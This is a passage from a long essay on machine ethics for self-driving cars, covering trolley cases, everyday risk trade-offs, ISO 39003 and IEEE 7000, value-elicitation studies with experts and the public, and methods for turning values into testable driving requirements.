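Keeling calls the question of which values the driving software should reflect the "moral design problem", and he thinks trolley cases help answer it even if they never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes gases whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but we can still learn a good deal about real gases from the law. Similarly, an artificial case can show whether a feature of an action, such as killing someone instead of letting them die, makes a moral difference.

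He answers the objection about certainty in a similar way. In his formula for choosing under risk, trolley cases bear only on $u$, the moral value of each outcome, which the car needs whether or not the outcomes are certain. This reply is good but incomplete. People also disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs them when no harm follows, and trolley cases can't help settle that because they contain no risk.

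Keeling concedes that trolley cases can't give the whole answer, because they leave out who caused the danger and any special duty a manufacturer may have to its passengers. He also accepts a decisive objection to using them as inputs for a crash program. The philosopher Derek Leben, for example, proposed that a car compare everyone's chances of survival under each action and choose the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. Keeling replies that a car may not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances, and that explicit rules like Leben's fit badly with software that learns its behaviour.

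Trolley cases can still be used to test principles. Keeling gives the example of a principle from Kamm. Roughly, it allows an act that kills one person if the death is part of the same event that saves more people, but forbids the act if the death is merely a means to saving them. Engineers and philosophers could consider such a principle when they discuss a design, without programming it into the car.

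The objections are therefore good reasons not to use trolley cases as the list of situations to specify and simulate, but reviewers can still use them to question a draft requirement. If a draft requires the car to minimise total expected harm, a reviewer could ask whether the car should swerve onto the pavement and hit one bystander to spare two people who have run into the road. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, whose work Nyholm discusses, think it matters whether a person was already involved in the danger. If the reviewer agrees, the draft needs to limit when the car may move danger onto people who were not already involved.

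The requirements still need to cover collisions that the car cannot avoid, because the car will do something in them even if nobody has specified what. Some governments' advisers have written rules for these crashes. By 2023, Nyholm had softened his view of the comparison with trolley problems, writing that it is at least indirectly useful because working out the differences clarifies what matters in real crashes.

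### Everyday situations

The engineer Noah Goodall warns in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) that trolley cases could marginalise the whole field if the public thinks they are its only ethical problem. Himmelreich turned to everyday situations after joining Stanford's automotive research centre, where he expected to discuss whose life a car should save but found the engineers discussing how it should approach a crossing. He recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that he first thought the crossing question was easy.

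It gets harder if a parked van hides the kerb. Suppose a pedestrian could emerge from behind the van when the car is 8 metres away. To stop in time, the car must keep its speed $v$ low enough that

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le 8$$

where $t$ is the delay before the brakes take hold, here 0.3 seconds, and $a$ is the braking rate. With emergency braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car can approach at about 19 mph (31 km/h). If it is to stop with moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared, it has to approach at just under 14 mph (22 km/h), which costs the passengers about a second and a half over the last 100 feet. Physics can't tell the engineers whether sparing people an emergency stop is worth that delay. Neither speed protects a child who runs out two metres ahead, and as Himmelreich points out, a car that never went faster than walking pace would be too slow to be useful.

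Overtaking a cyclist involves a similar choice. A wider gap lowers the cyclist's risk but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic, while waiting for a better opening delays everyone behind. Engineers have to ask cyclists how much room they need to feel safe. If the car has a lorry on one side and a cyclist on the other, even moving 20 centimetres away from the lorry within its lane makes the passengers slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Krügel and Uhl argue that cars distribute risk between road users like this in regular traffic, whether or not anyone intended it, and that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" does not remove the question of how to distribute it.

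Yielding raises a question of fairness. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which black pedestrians had twice as many cars drive past them as white pedestrians did before they could cross, and waited about a third longer. A planner trained to imitate human drivers might learn the same habit.

The car can also do serious harm without hitting anyone, so a list that contains only collisions would be incomplete. For example, a car that stops as a precaution when its software can't interpret a scene might block the only lane to a hospital and delay an ambulance whose patient needs treatment within minutes.

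### How small risks add up

A risk too small to notice in one car adds up across a fleet. Suppose a company lets its cars pass cyclists with a gap of 1.3 metres instead of 1.5, and this raises the chance of injuring a cyclist from 1 in 10 million per trip to 1.3 in 10 million (all figures in this example are invented). At 2 million trips a day, or 730 million a year, the number of injured cyclists would rise from about 73 a year to about 95.

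If a true tunnel case came up once in a billion trips, the same fleet would encounter one about every 16 months. A rule for that case would determine who died, while the wider gap would prevent injuries to about 22 cyclists a year. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but the tunnel case would have to be far more common to deserve most of the attention.

The change would also be hard to detect by counting injuries. In a trial of 100,000 trips, the company's cars would probably injure no cyclists with either gap, and the company might conclude that the two gaps were equally safe. It should instead measure something it can observe on every pass, such as the gap itself or whether the cyclist swerves.

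### ISO 39003

In July 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 39003:2023, *Road traffic safety (RTS)*, a standard on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. It has clauses on behaviour within a lane (including braking), changing lanes, yielding to emergency vehicles, protecting other road users, and what to do when the vehicle can't function as intended. One of its thirteen clauses on driving policy covers unavoidable collisions, which is close to the balance Himmelreich and Roff wanted.

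The standard also defines a "driving action policy", a statement that the software must find to be true before the car acts, such as "The forecast gap to the cyclist is at least 1.5 metres". In the terms used earlier, this is a constraint on the planner. The ethical framework behind these policies consists of a purpose, values, principles and a process. ISO strongly recommends road safety as the purpose and suggests the United Nations' universal values, such as human dignity, but users may choose different values and principles to suit their country or organisation.

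The ISO standard's stated aim is to make sure that designers don't overlook important aspects of the car's behaviour, and companies may certify themselves against it. It sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions, such as how wide the gap to a cyclist should be. ISO also states that the document offers no guidance on methodology, such as how a company should work out that gap. That disclaimer seems a little too strong, since the standard contains clauses on constructing and evaluating maxims.

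A checklist can be useful without agreed answers, for the same reason that NHTSA's 2016 request for explanations could have been. But if one company's cars pass cyclists at 1 metre and another's at 2, both companies could certify that they had considered the matter, and a cyclist couldn't learn from either certificate how much room the car would leave. The standard also formally applies only to level 5 vehicles, which excludes a robotaxi limited to one city, although its operator could still use the checklist.

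### Wider lists of requirements

*Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) covers much more than driving. It lists ten technical requirements, including safety, security, privacy, transparency and environmental sustainability, and ten social ones, including accountability, freedom, trust and the involvement of stakeholders. Access to transport is not listed separately and appears only in the discussion of beneficence, the duty to do good.

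The wider view includes decisions that no list of manoeuvres would contain. Holstein and colleagues cite a study which found that an automated car could have detected the pedestrian in anywhere from under 30% to over 90% of fatal pedestrian crashes, depending on its sensors. The best sensors may be too expensive for an ordinary car, so choosing the sensors may affect pedestrians' safety more than tuning the planner. Access to self-driving services similarly depends on fares and service areas. Roff doubts that companies would have much reason to send delivery cars to poor districts far from any supermarket, however well the cars drove.

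Most entries on these lists are values or topics that a tester could not check a car against. The suggested approach for algorithmic fairness, for example, is only a note that it relates to transparency and to explaining decisions. The selection is also partly a matter of judgement. Holstein and colleagues drew it from existing guidelines and literature searches, without a full systematic review, and discussed it at public events and with four academic experts and one practitioner. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) extends the list to other robots. The three researchers independently ranked the entries for each type of robot. Their rankings differed, and they concluded that teams from several disciplines should set priorities for each application.

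### Criteria for a defensible scope

A company can list the ordinary manoeuvres within its operational design domain and everyone each manoeuvre affects, including people who never come near the car, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance. It can then rank the situations by how often they occur, how much the car's behaviour changes the chance of harm, and how serious the harm would be. Harm should include delay and fright as well as injury.

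Ranking situations by total harm alone would be a mistake, because it can hide a risk that falls on a small group. Wheelchair users setting off from the kerb may account for a tiny share of all crossings, but the requirements should cover them if the car is worse at predicting their movements than those of other pedestrians.

Each entry should also describe something the car can detect and respond to. The car can't detect that "a child will die unless the passenger does", but it can detect that it "is approaching a place where a person could emerge within its stopping distance". The second description also covers both the tunnel and the van at the crossing. One more entry should cover collisions that the car can no longer avoid.

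The company should assign values that the planner can't serve, such as privacy or access, to a named person or team elsewhere in the company, or they are likely to be dropped. It should also record which situations it has left out and why, so that others can challenge the omissions, and review them whenever the service changes. For example, encounters with ambulances that were rare enough to leave out may become daily if the service expands to the streets around a hospital.

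## Finding out whose values are at stake

Engineers can see from a list of driving situations whom each one affects, but not what those people want from the car. An engineer might assume that a pedestrian at a crossing wants to get across quickly, when the pedestrian mostly wants some sign that the car has noticed them. The engineer might also forget the driver behind, who has to brake whenever the car does. Asking people what they value, known as elicitation, should catch both mistakes. Researchers have tried it with engineers, academic experts, students playing roles and members of the public, and the answers differ enough to lead to different car designs.

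### Value sensitive design

Much of this research draws on value sensitive design, a method developed since the 1990s for basing a technology's features on the values of everyone it affects. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) divides the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers combine and repeat as a design develops. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) covers fourteen techniques, starting with the analysis of direct and indirect stakeholders.

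The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* defines direct stakeholders as people who interact with a technology or its output, and indirect stakeholders as people who are affected by it without using it. The car's passenger is a direct stakeholder, and someone who lives beside a crossing and hears every car brake is an indirect one. A pedestrian who watches the car to decide whether to step out is arguably interacting with it, which makes pedestrians harder to classify, but including them matters more than choosing the label. The method's website, *About VSD*, adds a category of excluded stakeholders, which for a robotaxi booked only by smartphone might include people who don't own one.

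A driverless family car called autoELF shows how the three investigations fit together. *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) describes plans for a car that can carry children or elderly relatives without another adult. One planned function monitors passengers' health so the car can respond to a medical emergency.

In a conceptual investigation, designers think through whom the technology affects, what each value means and where values may conflict. The autoELF designers could foresee that monitoring would protect passengers' health but might intrude on their privacy. Empirical investigations check such guesses with interviews, surveys and other social science methods, so the designers would ask likely passengers whether, and how much, they mind the monitoring. In a technical investigation, designers examine how particular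 mechanisms support or harm a value and look for better ones. For example, if some passengers care more about privacy and others about their health, the car could leave monitoring off until a passenger agrees to it.

Graubohm and colleagues give an example of a requirement this process could produce: "the system shall delete health data of passengers after their ride is completed". A tester could check it, but it needs a time limit, because deleting the data a year later would also comply.

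The team listed ten groups of stakeholders, from users to the authorities that approve new vehicles. It then split the users into passengers and "indirect users", mainly relatives who book and supervise the rides. This distinction revealed a conflict that engineers could easily miss if they thought only of "the user". Preventing a child from changing the destination serves the parents' interest in safety but restricts the child's freedom. Graubohm and colleagues suggest that each family could adjust the tracking and video supervision to suit its priorities, but if the parents control the settings, this resolves the conflict in their favour.

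All of this was conceptual work by the design team, who still planned to interview stakeholders and acknowledged that a car for sale would need outside experts. The team also left other road users out of its analysis of the functions inside the car, because it reasoned that anything that interferes with traffic, such as opening a door, depends on the driving function. That is reasonable only if whoever specifies the driving function consults cyclists about the danger from opening doors.

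### Engineers imagining other people's values

Millar and colleagues thought value sensitive design was too open-ended for engineers, who want efficient, reliable and consistent procedures. They turned it into a fixed series of short exercises, refined these in seven pilot workshops, and then studied a single four-hour workshop at Stanford. The 16 participants came from companies affiliated with the university's automotive research centre, and most were engineers. They worked in groups of three or four, and the organisers separated co-workers so they wouldn't fall into their usual roles.

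Each group began with about 15 minutes on the crossing scene without any guidance. After a 20-minute introduction, the groups returned to the same scene and worked through five steps:

1. List everyone the decision affects, directly or indirectly. The groups had five minutes and a target of at least 20 stakeholders, followed by ten minutes to add names from one another's lists.
2. Choose three to five of these stakeholders and write down their goals and values. Goals are concrete, such as getting home, while values are more abstract, such as mobility.
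3. Describe up to four value conflicts (the workbook calls them "tensions") by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …".
4. Try to resolve one of the conflicts, by removing it, by compromising or by choosing one value over the other.
5. Sketch a solution and present it to the other groups. It could be a technical design, a general principle or a plan for consulting stakeholders.

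For the third step, a group might write that the passenger's comfort conflicts with the pedestrian's mobility because a car that won't brake hard can't yield to the pedestrian once it is close. This is more useful to an engineer than a list of values because it identifies the people and the behaviour in dispute.

The workshop ended with a recorded discussion, and two of the researchers independently searched the transcript for recurring themes. The participants liked the process, and several thought they could use parts of it at work. One said that people in other stakeholder exercises tended to implicitly put one group ahead of the rest, whereas treating conflicts as a separate step had made them weigh the alternatives. The lists of stakeholders also grew much longer after the opening exercise, in which some groups had named the pedestrian and the person in the car. Some of this growth was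 inevitable, though, because the organisers had asked for at least 20 stakeholders and encouraged the groups to borrow from each other.

Participants had trouble with two of the steps. One participant found it easy to think of stakeholders but "really difficult" to say what values each one held. The researchers had already noticed this problem in the pilots, which is why participants also list goals in the second step. Participants also wanted a logical way to cut the long list down to a few key stakeholders, and worried that they were choosing based on their own morals or biases. The researchers had deliberately left this choice open so that groups wouldn't automatically pick the most obvious people.

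The participants were right to worry, because a group that leaves out the driver of the car behind will probably never consider the risk of a rear-end collision. A company could make the choice less arbitrary by requiring every group to keep whoever faces the worst injury and whoever has the least say in the design.

Almost all the evidence for the workshop's benefits comes from what participants said at the end. No control group spent the same four hours on the crossing without the exercises, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time or a second attempt. The researchers also didn't test whether the later designs were better than the earlier ones, or track what participants did back at their companies. The study therefore supports the claim that engineers can complete the process and find it useful, but it doesn't show that the process leads to better cars.

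All the participants worked in or around the industry, so the values on the whiteboards were their ideas of what other people care about. One participant pointed out that stakeholders might surprise the engineers if asked, and might then behave differently from what they had said.

### Sharing out 80 points

Flipse and Puylaert (2017), in *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements Using a Constructive Dialogue*, began by interviewing one representative each of government, manufacturers, likely buyers and unlikely buyers, plus two experts from a Dutch drivers' association. Because people often find it hard to discuss values in the abstract, each interviewee used scissors, glue and pictures of cars to make a brochure for an ideal self-driving car.

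The six interviews produced 72 statements. Three other experts grouped most of these into seven values: safety, traffic flow, liability, access for everyone, self-determination, equality, and being able to spend travel time differently. No interviewee had raised security against hacking and theft, but the researchers added it as an eighth value because it was common in the literature.

Next, 144 people each divided 80 points among the eight values. Each group's result is its "value profile". Likely buyers (58 people), other road users (70) and government representatives (nine) all ranked safety highest, while manufacturers ranked it lower. But only seven manufacturers took part, and they disagreed about safety more than any other group did.

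The researchers couldn't recruit real representatives for the final workshops, so engineering students and graduates played the four roles. Each player placed ten poker chips on a board of values, and the group then placed another 40 together and turned the values into requirements. One requirement was that self-driving cars should cause 95% fewer accidents than current cars. The discussions also showed that players meant different things by the same words. The player representing other road users wanted "safety" to include feeling safe, and "self-determination" meant privacy to some players and the driver's autonomy to others.

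Flipse and Puylaert wanted to demonstrate a method and did not claim their results were representative. Even with a better sample, an engineer couldn't copy the points into a cost function. Someone who gives 30 points to safety and 10 to traffic flow hasn't said how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a 1% chance of injury. The profiles are more useful for finding out which groups disagree, and about what.

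### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues used interviews to collect reasons instead of points. The interviews, conducted from Delft University of Technology, were based on meaningful human control, a theory the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018. The theory grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where people feared that a machine might kill the wrong targets and leave nobody clearly responsible.

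In this theory, people can have control over a car without steering it. The Delft study uses the theory's "tracking" condition, under which an automated system should respond to the relevant reasons of the people concerned. "Reasons" here are the values, intentions and expectations that would justify an action, rather than whatever happens to motivate someone. A car with nobody at the wheel could satisfy the condition at the crossing if its speed responded appropriately to the pedestrian's safety and the passenger's wish to arrive on time. If the software ignored the pedestrian, the car could fail the condition even with a driver ready to take over.

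To find out which reasons a car should respond to, the researchers invited 35 experts, of whom 18 took part, 12 from academia and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel, in fields that included motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology and law. They answered a questionnaire during an online interview, beginning with what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter. The researchers separated each behaviour that an expert recommended, such as slowing near pedestrians, from the reason for it, such as protecting vulnerable people. Where an expert gave no explicit reason, they sometimes inferred one from the context. They ended up with 13 categories:

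| Category of reason | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Follow traffic law, which also makes the car predictable |
| Social legitimacy | Avoid movements that seem threatening |
| Environmental responsibility* | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to cut emissions |
| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians the same consideration as people in vehicles |
| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Avoid needless stops that disrupt traffic |
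| User and public acceptance* | Drive so that passengers feel safe and don't intervene |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Respect local customs about who yields |
| Risk minimisation and safety assurance | Leave extra room when something blocks the view |
| Human interaction management | Slow down to show a pedestrian that the car is yielding |
| Comfort and user experience | Avoid harsh braking |
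| Continuous vehicle control* | Monitor the surroundings for the whole trip |
| Driver and system vigilance* | Don't depend on a human staying alert |
| Control transition* | Warn the driver in good time before handing over |

The asterisks mark categories that rest on a single expert's answer. The list works best as a checklist, since it doesn't measure how widely experts share each concern. Several entries conflict at the crossing. For example, slowing early reassures the pedestrian but may cause the needless delay that other experts warned about.

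The experts then watched a video and read a description of the scene. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. The opposite lane is empty for now, but solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is visible. The researchers asked what everyone would do next, and why. Some of the experts also said what the car *should* do, although the researchers hadn't asked that.

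Those who thought the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly explained that developers program cars to obey the law and avoid risk. Others predicted it would overtake, and five experts expected a human driver to take over and do it. On what the car should do, several experts favoured overtaking, even across the lines. They argued that following would disrupt traffic, frustrate passengers, make the cyclist uneasy, raise emissions or turn the public against such cars. Only one expert, who was also the only specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind.

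Some of the disagreement was about facts that the description left open. Experts who imagined a car with a driver on standby could leave the problem to the driver, while those who didn't had to say what the software should do. One expected the car to overtake because British law permits drivers to pass a cyclist who is travelling below 10 mph. The experts also didn't know how long the cyclist would be in the way. The car travels at half speed behind the cyclist, so the passenger arrives 30 seconds late if the cyclist turns off after a minute, but 20 minutes late if the cyclist is going all the way to the office.

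Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the answers. Safety always comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but may depart from it within careful limits when a rule conflicts with a more important value. When strict obedience would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, the car should choose the practical option, as long as safety is "fully maintained".

How often the car can use this permission depends on how that proviso is read. Overtaking nearly always adds some risk, and one of the experts observed that a car allowed no risk might never move. If "fully maintained" means no added risk, the car can hardly ever use the permission. If it allows a little added risk, somebody has to decide how much. In the cyclist case, no safe passing zone was visible, so the safety guideline might rule out overtaking before anyone considered the law. Experts also cited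 safety on both sides, some to avoid a risky manoeuvre and others to avoid holding up the traffic behind.

### The public on the same question

Members of the British public gave a different answer about a similar cyclist. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,502 responses to an online survey about a self-driving bus in a city. Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). One statement was that the bus should not break the rules of the road to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist travelling at 14 mph. The average rating was 7.68, and 41% of respondents agreed completely.

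The next statement was that the bus *should* break the rules to avoid a collision, for example by swerving across the lines to miss a pedestrian who had stepped into the road. Its average score was 7.32. So most respondents seem to have accepted preventing harm, but not saving time, as a reason to break the rule.

The two studies don't match exactly. The British question was about a bus and didn't mention an empty lane or a passenger with a meeting to attend. The Delft experts who favoured overtaking also gave reasons besides the passenger's lost time, which might have persuaded some survey respondents. But the gap is large enough that a company that consulted only experts could build a car whose behaviour much of the public would object to.

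Reed and colleagues also held two workshops in London, each about three hours long, with 15 people in total. Participants were stricter about the law than the survey respondents. Several insisted that the bus must always obey the rules, and most of the group that discussed an ambulance stuck behind the bus opposed moving through a red light to let it pass. Survey respondents had tended to favour breaking the rules in such cases. One workshop participant then pointed out that a bus that always obeyed the law would wait forever at a traffic light stuck on red.

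The importance of legality also depended on how the researchers measured it. When workshop participants ranked eight values directly, legality came third on average, behind the safety of other road users and trust. When the researchers calculated priorities from the survey ratings, legality ranked low because respondents approved of breaking rules to prevent harm. Someone can rank the law near the top and still want a bus to break it in an emergency, so engineers need to ask about specific situations as well as values.

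The researchers drew several "ethical red lines" from the survey and workshops, principles that seemed to have broad support. For instance, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety and should not take risks to save time or money.

### Who was missing

Even the British survey did not reach everyone. Reed and colleagues recruited most respondents through Facebook, and nine people who had agreed to attend the workshops did not come. In the Dutch study of value profiles, 78 of the 119 people who gave their age were between 21 and 30. Suryana and colleagues suggest that future studies add regulators, insurers and urban planners. Cyclists would be at least as useful to include, since the study is about overtaking a cyclist.

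Children are largely absent too, although autoELF is intended to carry them and they are among the pedestrians most likely to do something unexpected. A participant in one of the London workshops asked what would happen if the bus were bad at predicting how children behave. A parent can raise that concern but is less likely to know how an approaching car looks from a child's height.

A general survey can include a small group and still obscure its views in the average. Suppose that 15 of 1,502 respondents use wheelchairs, and that they all give 0 to a statement that everyone else rates 8. The average falls only to 7.92. Researchers would have to recruit wheelchair users as a separate group and report that group's answers separately.

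Experts can answer some questions on the public's behalf. They know what sensors can detect, and they may foresee effects such as the risks that build up in a queue behind a slow vehicle. Members of the public may misjudge both the sensors' abilities and these effects. Reed and colleagues suspect that some of their participants disagreed because they understood the technology differently. They propose showing people simulations of a vehicle's behaviour and asking whether it is acceptable.

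When experts say that cyclists dislike having a car behind them, they are making a claim about cyclists, which researchers should check by asking or observing some. Whether the cyclist's discomfort justifies crossing the lines is a moral question, and a specialist in motion planning has no special authority on it. The make-up of a panel can also affect its answer. With six legal specialists instead of one, the Delft interviews might have produced a much stronger case for staying behind the cyclist.

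### From what people value to what the car should do

Even if researchers consulted everyone, they would learn only what people value. The philosopher David Hume is the usual source cited for the argument that nobody can derive what *ought* to be purely from what *is*.

The British workshops illustrate Keeling's worry that the public could endorse an immoral principle. The organisers described a dog running in front of the bus while a moped followed too closely behind. One participant would rather put the moped rider at risk than the dog, because the rider was breaking the law. Another described people who behave illegally as "fair game". Few engineers would want to build that into a bus, even if a majority agreed with it. Reed and colleagues didn't recommend it either, and one of their red lines is that vehicles should protect all road users equally, although they acknowledge that not every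 participant thought so. Reed and colleagues were probably right, but they were making a moral judgement as well as reporting a result.

Value sensitive design allows for such judgements. Under an earlier definition, which Graubohm and colleagues quote, a value is whatever a person or group considers important in life, and that could include punishing careless moped riders. The current definition in *About VSD* adds "a focus on ethics and morality", so designers have to decide which of the things people care about carry moral weight. The website also distinguishes designers' values from stakeholders' values, which should make it easier to notice when designers are choosing the answers they already agreed with.

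A company can make this step open to challenge. Suppose that pedestrians at the crossing say they want a clear sign that the car has seen them, while passengers say they don't want to slow down for people who aren't going to cross. The company should record who said each thing and test the factual parts, such as whether slowing earlier reassures pedestrians and how many seconds it adds to the trip. It should then give a reason for its decision other than the number of people on each side. One London participant, for example, argued that other road users' safety should come before the passengers' because people outside the bus had not chosen to take part in the risk. A passenger who disagrees could reply that pedestrians also choose to take risks when they step into the road, and the company would have to answer that objection.

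## Breaking a value down into testable requirements

A company that has decided its cars should protect pedestrians still has to work out what a car should do at a particular kerb. If engineers write down each step from the value to a specific requirement, such as a speed limit, other people can check each one. Without those steps, nobody could tell later whether the engineers had chosen the limit to protect pedestrians or because it suited the software.

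### The values hierarchy

In 2013, the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a simple way to break a value down into testable requirements. He restated it in *Design for values* (2024). The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. A norm is a general rule of conduct that serves a value, such as "give way to people who are waiting to cross".

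The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes an example about housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that each hen should have enough living space. That norm requires at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, which is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check these figures with a tape measure, but meeting them does not establish that a hen is faring well.

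Van de Poel uses the term "specification" for turning a value into a norm, or a norm into a requirement. Specification depends on context, so designers need to understand the roads a car will use as well as the value. Before that, they have to decide what they mean by the value, a step he calls conceptualisation. Privacy, for instance, can mean that other people don't know things about you, that you control who knows them, or that information goes only where people find it appropriate (to your doctor, say, but not to your employer).

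The family car with health monitoring would need different features under each of these conceptions of privacy. If privacy is secrecy, the car should collect as little data as possible. If it is control, passengers need a way to choose who sees the data and to change their minds later. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, warn that designers often overlook this. The Delft institute's article proposes adding a fourth level to the hierarchy for the conception, which seems right, because otherwise a team can choose one without noticing.

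Breaking a value down can also weaken it. As Graubohm and colleagues present it, the family car's requirement to delete health data after a ride comes from a decision not to store the data. The requirement is weaker than the decision because it lets the car store the data until the ride ends.

Designers move up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is *for the sake of*. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) lists four forms this link can take. A requirement can be a means to a higher-level aim, as braking is a means to protecting a pedestrian. It can be a goal that contributes to the aim, such as recognising 99.9% of the people at the kerb. It can enable the aim without contributing directly, as when a car records near misses for engineers to study. Or it can remove an obstacle to the aim, such as dirt on a camera lens.

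Someone can accept a value and still reject a requirement based on it, because the requirement can't be deduced from the value. A person can care about hens, for example, and think 450 square centimetres each is far too little space. Aizenberg and van den Hoven make the same point about privacy, which people might break down into informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Those norms could be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting. Engineers therefore can't defend a bad requirement by pointing to the value it is meant to serve.

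Van de Poel set two conditions for deriving norms from a value. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be sufficient. A car that sounded its horn at everyone on the kerb might hit very few people, but scaring people off the road is not an appropriate way to protect them. "Never hit anyone on the crossing" is appropriate but insufficient, because people also step out beside the crossing. Each requirement derived from a norm must then be more specific than the norm about when it applies, what it aims at and what the car must do. Neither appropriateness nor sufficiency comes with a test, so two competent teams could defend different hierarchies for the same crossing.

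### Two requirements for the crossing

Suppose a company takes "protect pedestrians" to cover fright as well as injury. One norm that serves this value is that a person waiting at a crossing should be able to cross without danger or alarm. Here are two requirements that engineers might derive from it, with invented figures:

- Slow pass: while a person is standing within 1 metre of the kerb at a crossing, the car shall pass at no more than 10 mph.
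- Full stop: while a person is standing within 1 metre of the kerb at a crossing, the car shall stop before the crossing, and shall not move off until nobody is within that distance or on the crossing.

A tester can check either requirement from a recording. If a car travelling at 25 mph brakes at 3 metres per second squared and speeds up again at 2, the slow pass delays its passengers by about 2 seconds, and the full stop delays them by nearly 5 seconds plus however long the pedestrian takes.

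A requirement that lets cars pass slowly no longer ensures that the pedestrian can cross. Car after car could pass at 10 mph while the person waited, and each would comply. The pedestrian is also still in some danger, because if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, a car at 10 mph needs about 2.8 metres for an emergency stop and would hit someone who stepped out closer than that.

Stopping fully lets the person cross but can still alarm them, since the car may arrive at 25 mph and brake at the last moment. It also leaves the car stuck if the person is only waiting for a friend. A driver behind might lose patience and pull round the stopped car just as the person starts to cross.

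The engineers could add a braking limit to the full-stop requirement and let the car move off if the person hasn't stepped out after 4 seconds. But a wheelchair user who needs 5 seconds to get going would set off just as the car started to move. Each fix adds a number, and the engineers must decide again whom to favour when they choose it.

The upward question is useful here as well. An engineer could ask what the 1 metre is for. If the figure was chosen because the perception software happens to label people within 1 metre as "at the kerb", the team should measure where people actually wait, since neither requirement protects a cautious person standing a metre and a half back.

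*Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) proposes extending such a hierarchy down to requirements on only a system's inputs and outputs. Observers could then check the system's behaviour without understanding its internal workings, so the approach would suit planners that learn their behaviour. The proposal also uses a relation called "counts as" to make the role of context explicit. For example, passing at 10 mph might count as considerate on a quiet street, but not outside a school at closing time.

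Requirements should refer to the people who are present, whether or not the car detects them. If the full stop applied only when the car had detected a person, a car that failed to notice a wheelchair user could drive straight past and still comply. Testers should therefore establish who was present independently of the car's own sensors.

### Analysing principles into concepts

A team that starts from "protect pedestrians" will probably never write a requirement about explaining the car's decisions. A list of ethical principles is a broader starting point. *An ontology-based approach to engineering ethicality requirements* (Guizzardi, Amaral and colleagues, 2023) turns such principles into prompts for an analyst by using an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they are related.

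*Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering* (Guizzardi and Guizzardi, 2024) summarises the method for four principles: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and explicability. It analyses doing good as creating "gain events", which help a stakeholder get what they intend, and not doing harm as preventing "loss events", which hinder it. It analyses autonomy through delegation, where a passenger hands some decisions to the car and the analyst specifies the duties, permissions and powers that go with them. For explicability, the analyst identifies a decision and requires the car to reveal the options it had, the one it chose and the criteria it used. Analysts can write the resulting requirements in whatever format they already use.

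The method's running example is a driverless car. One beneficence requirement is that the car must stop "before a crosswalk every time there is a pedestrian waiting to cross it". An autonomy requirement is that "the car does not have permission to change destination without the passenger's explicit request". Under explicability, the car must explain why it decides to overtake or not overtake other vehicles.

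The crosswalk requirement is similar to the full-stop requirement and has the same faults. A tester also has to know whether the pedestrian was waiting to cross or just standing there. The destination requirement would stop the car from taking an unconscious passenger to hospital, and in a family car it would let the child rather than the parents choose the destination. Some of the other examples, such as leaving "enough distance" when overtaking or driving defensively, are hardly requirements at all. As with the Highway Code's "do not cut in", someone would still have to break them down.

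The method is therefore better for finding topics than for finishing requirements. Guizzardi, Amaral and colleagues validated it by comparing their results for the car with those of a similar case and by checking how much of the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI the method covered. Neither check involved engineers building a car, and in 2024 Guizzardi and Guizzardi still hoped to apply the method to real cases. They also planned to add justice to it. Until they do, the method does not directly prompt an analyst to ask whether the car yields to some groups of pedestrians less often than others.

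### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 is a voluntary standard that covers every step from consulting people to tracking requirements. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association for engineers, published it in September 2021. International standards bodies then adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Organisations of any size can use it alongside their existing development process.

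Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe how it works. Both of them helped to write the standard, so they are well informed but not neutral. A "Value Lead", who knows some moral philosophy and some engineering, guides the project. The team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, one for each of the main families of moral theory:

1. What values would the system affect, for good or ill, if people used it at scale?
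2. What would it do to the character of the people it affects in the long run?
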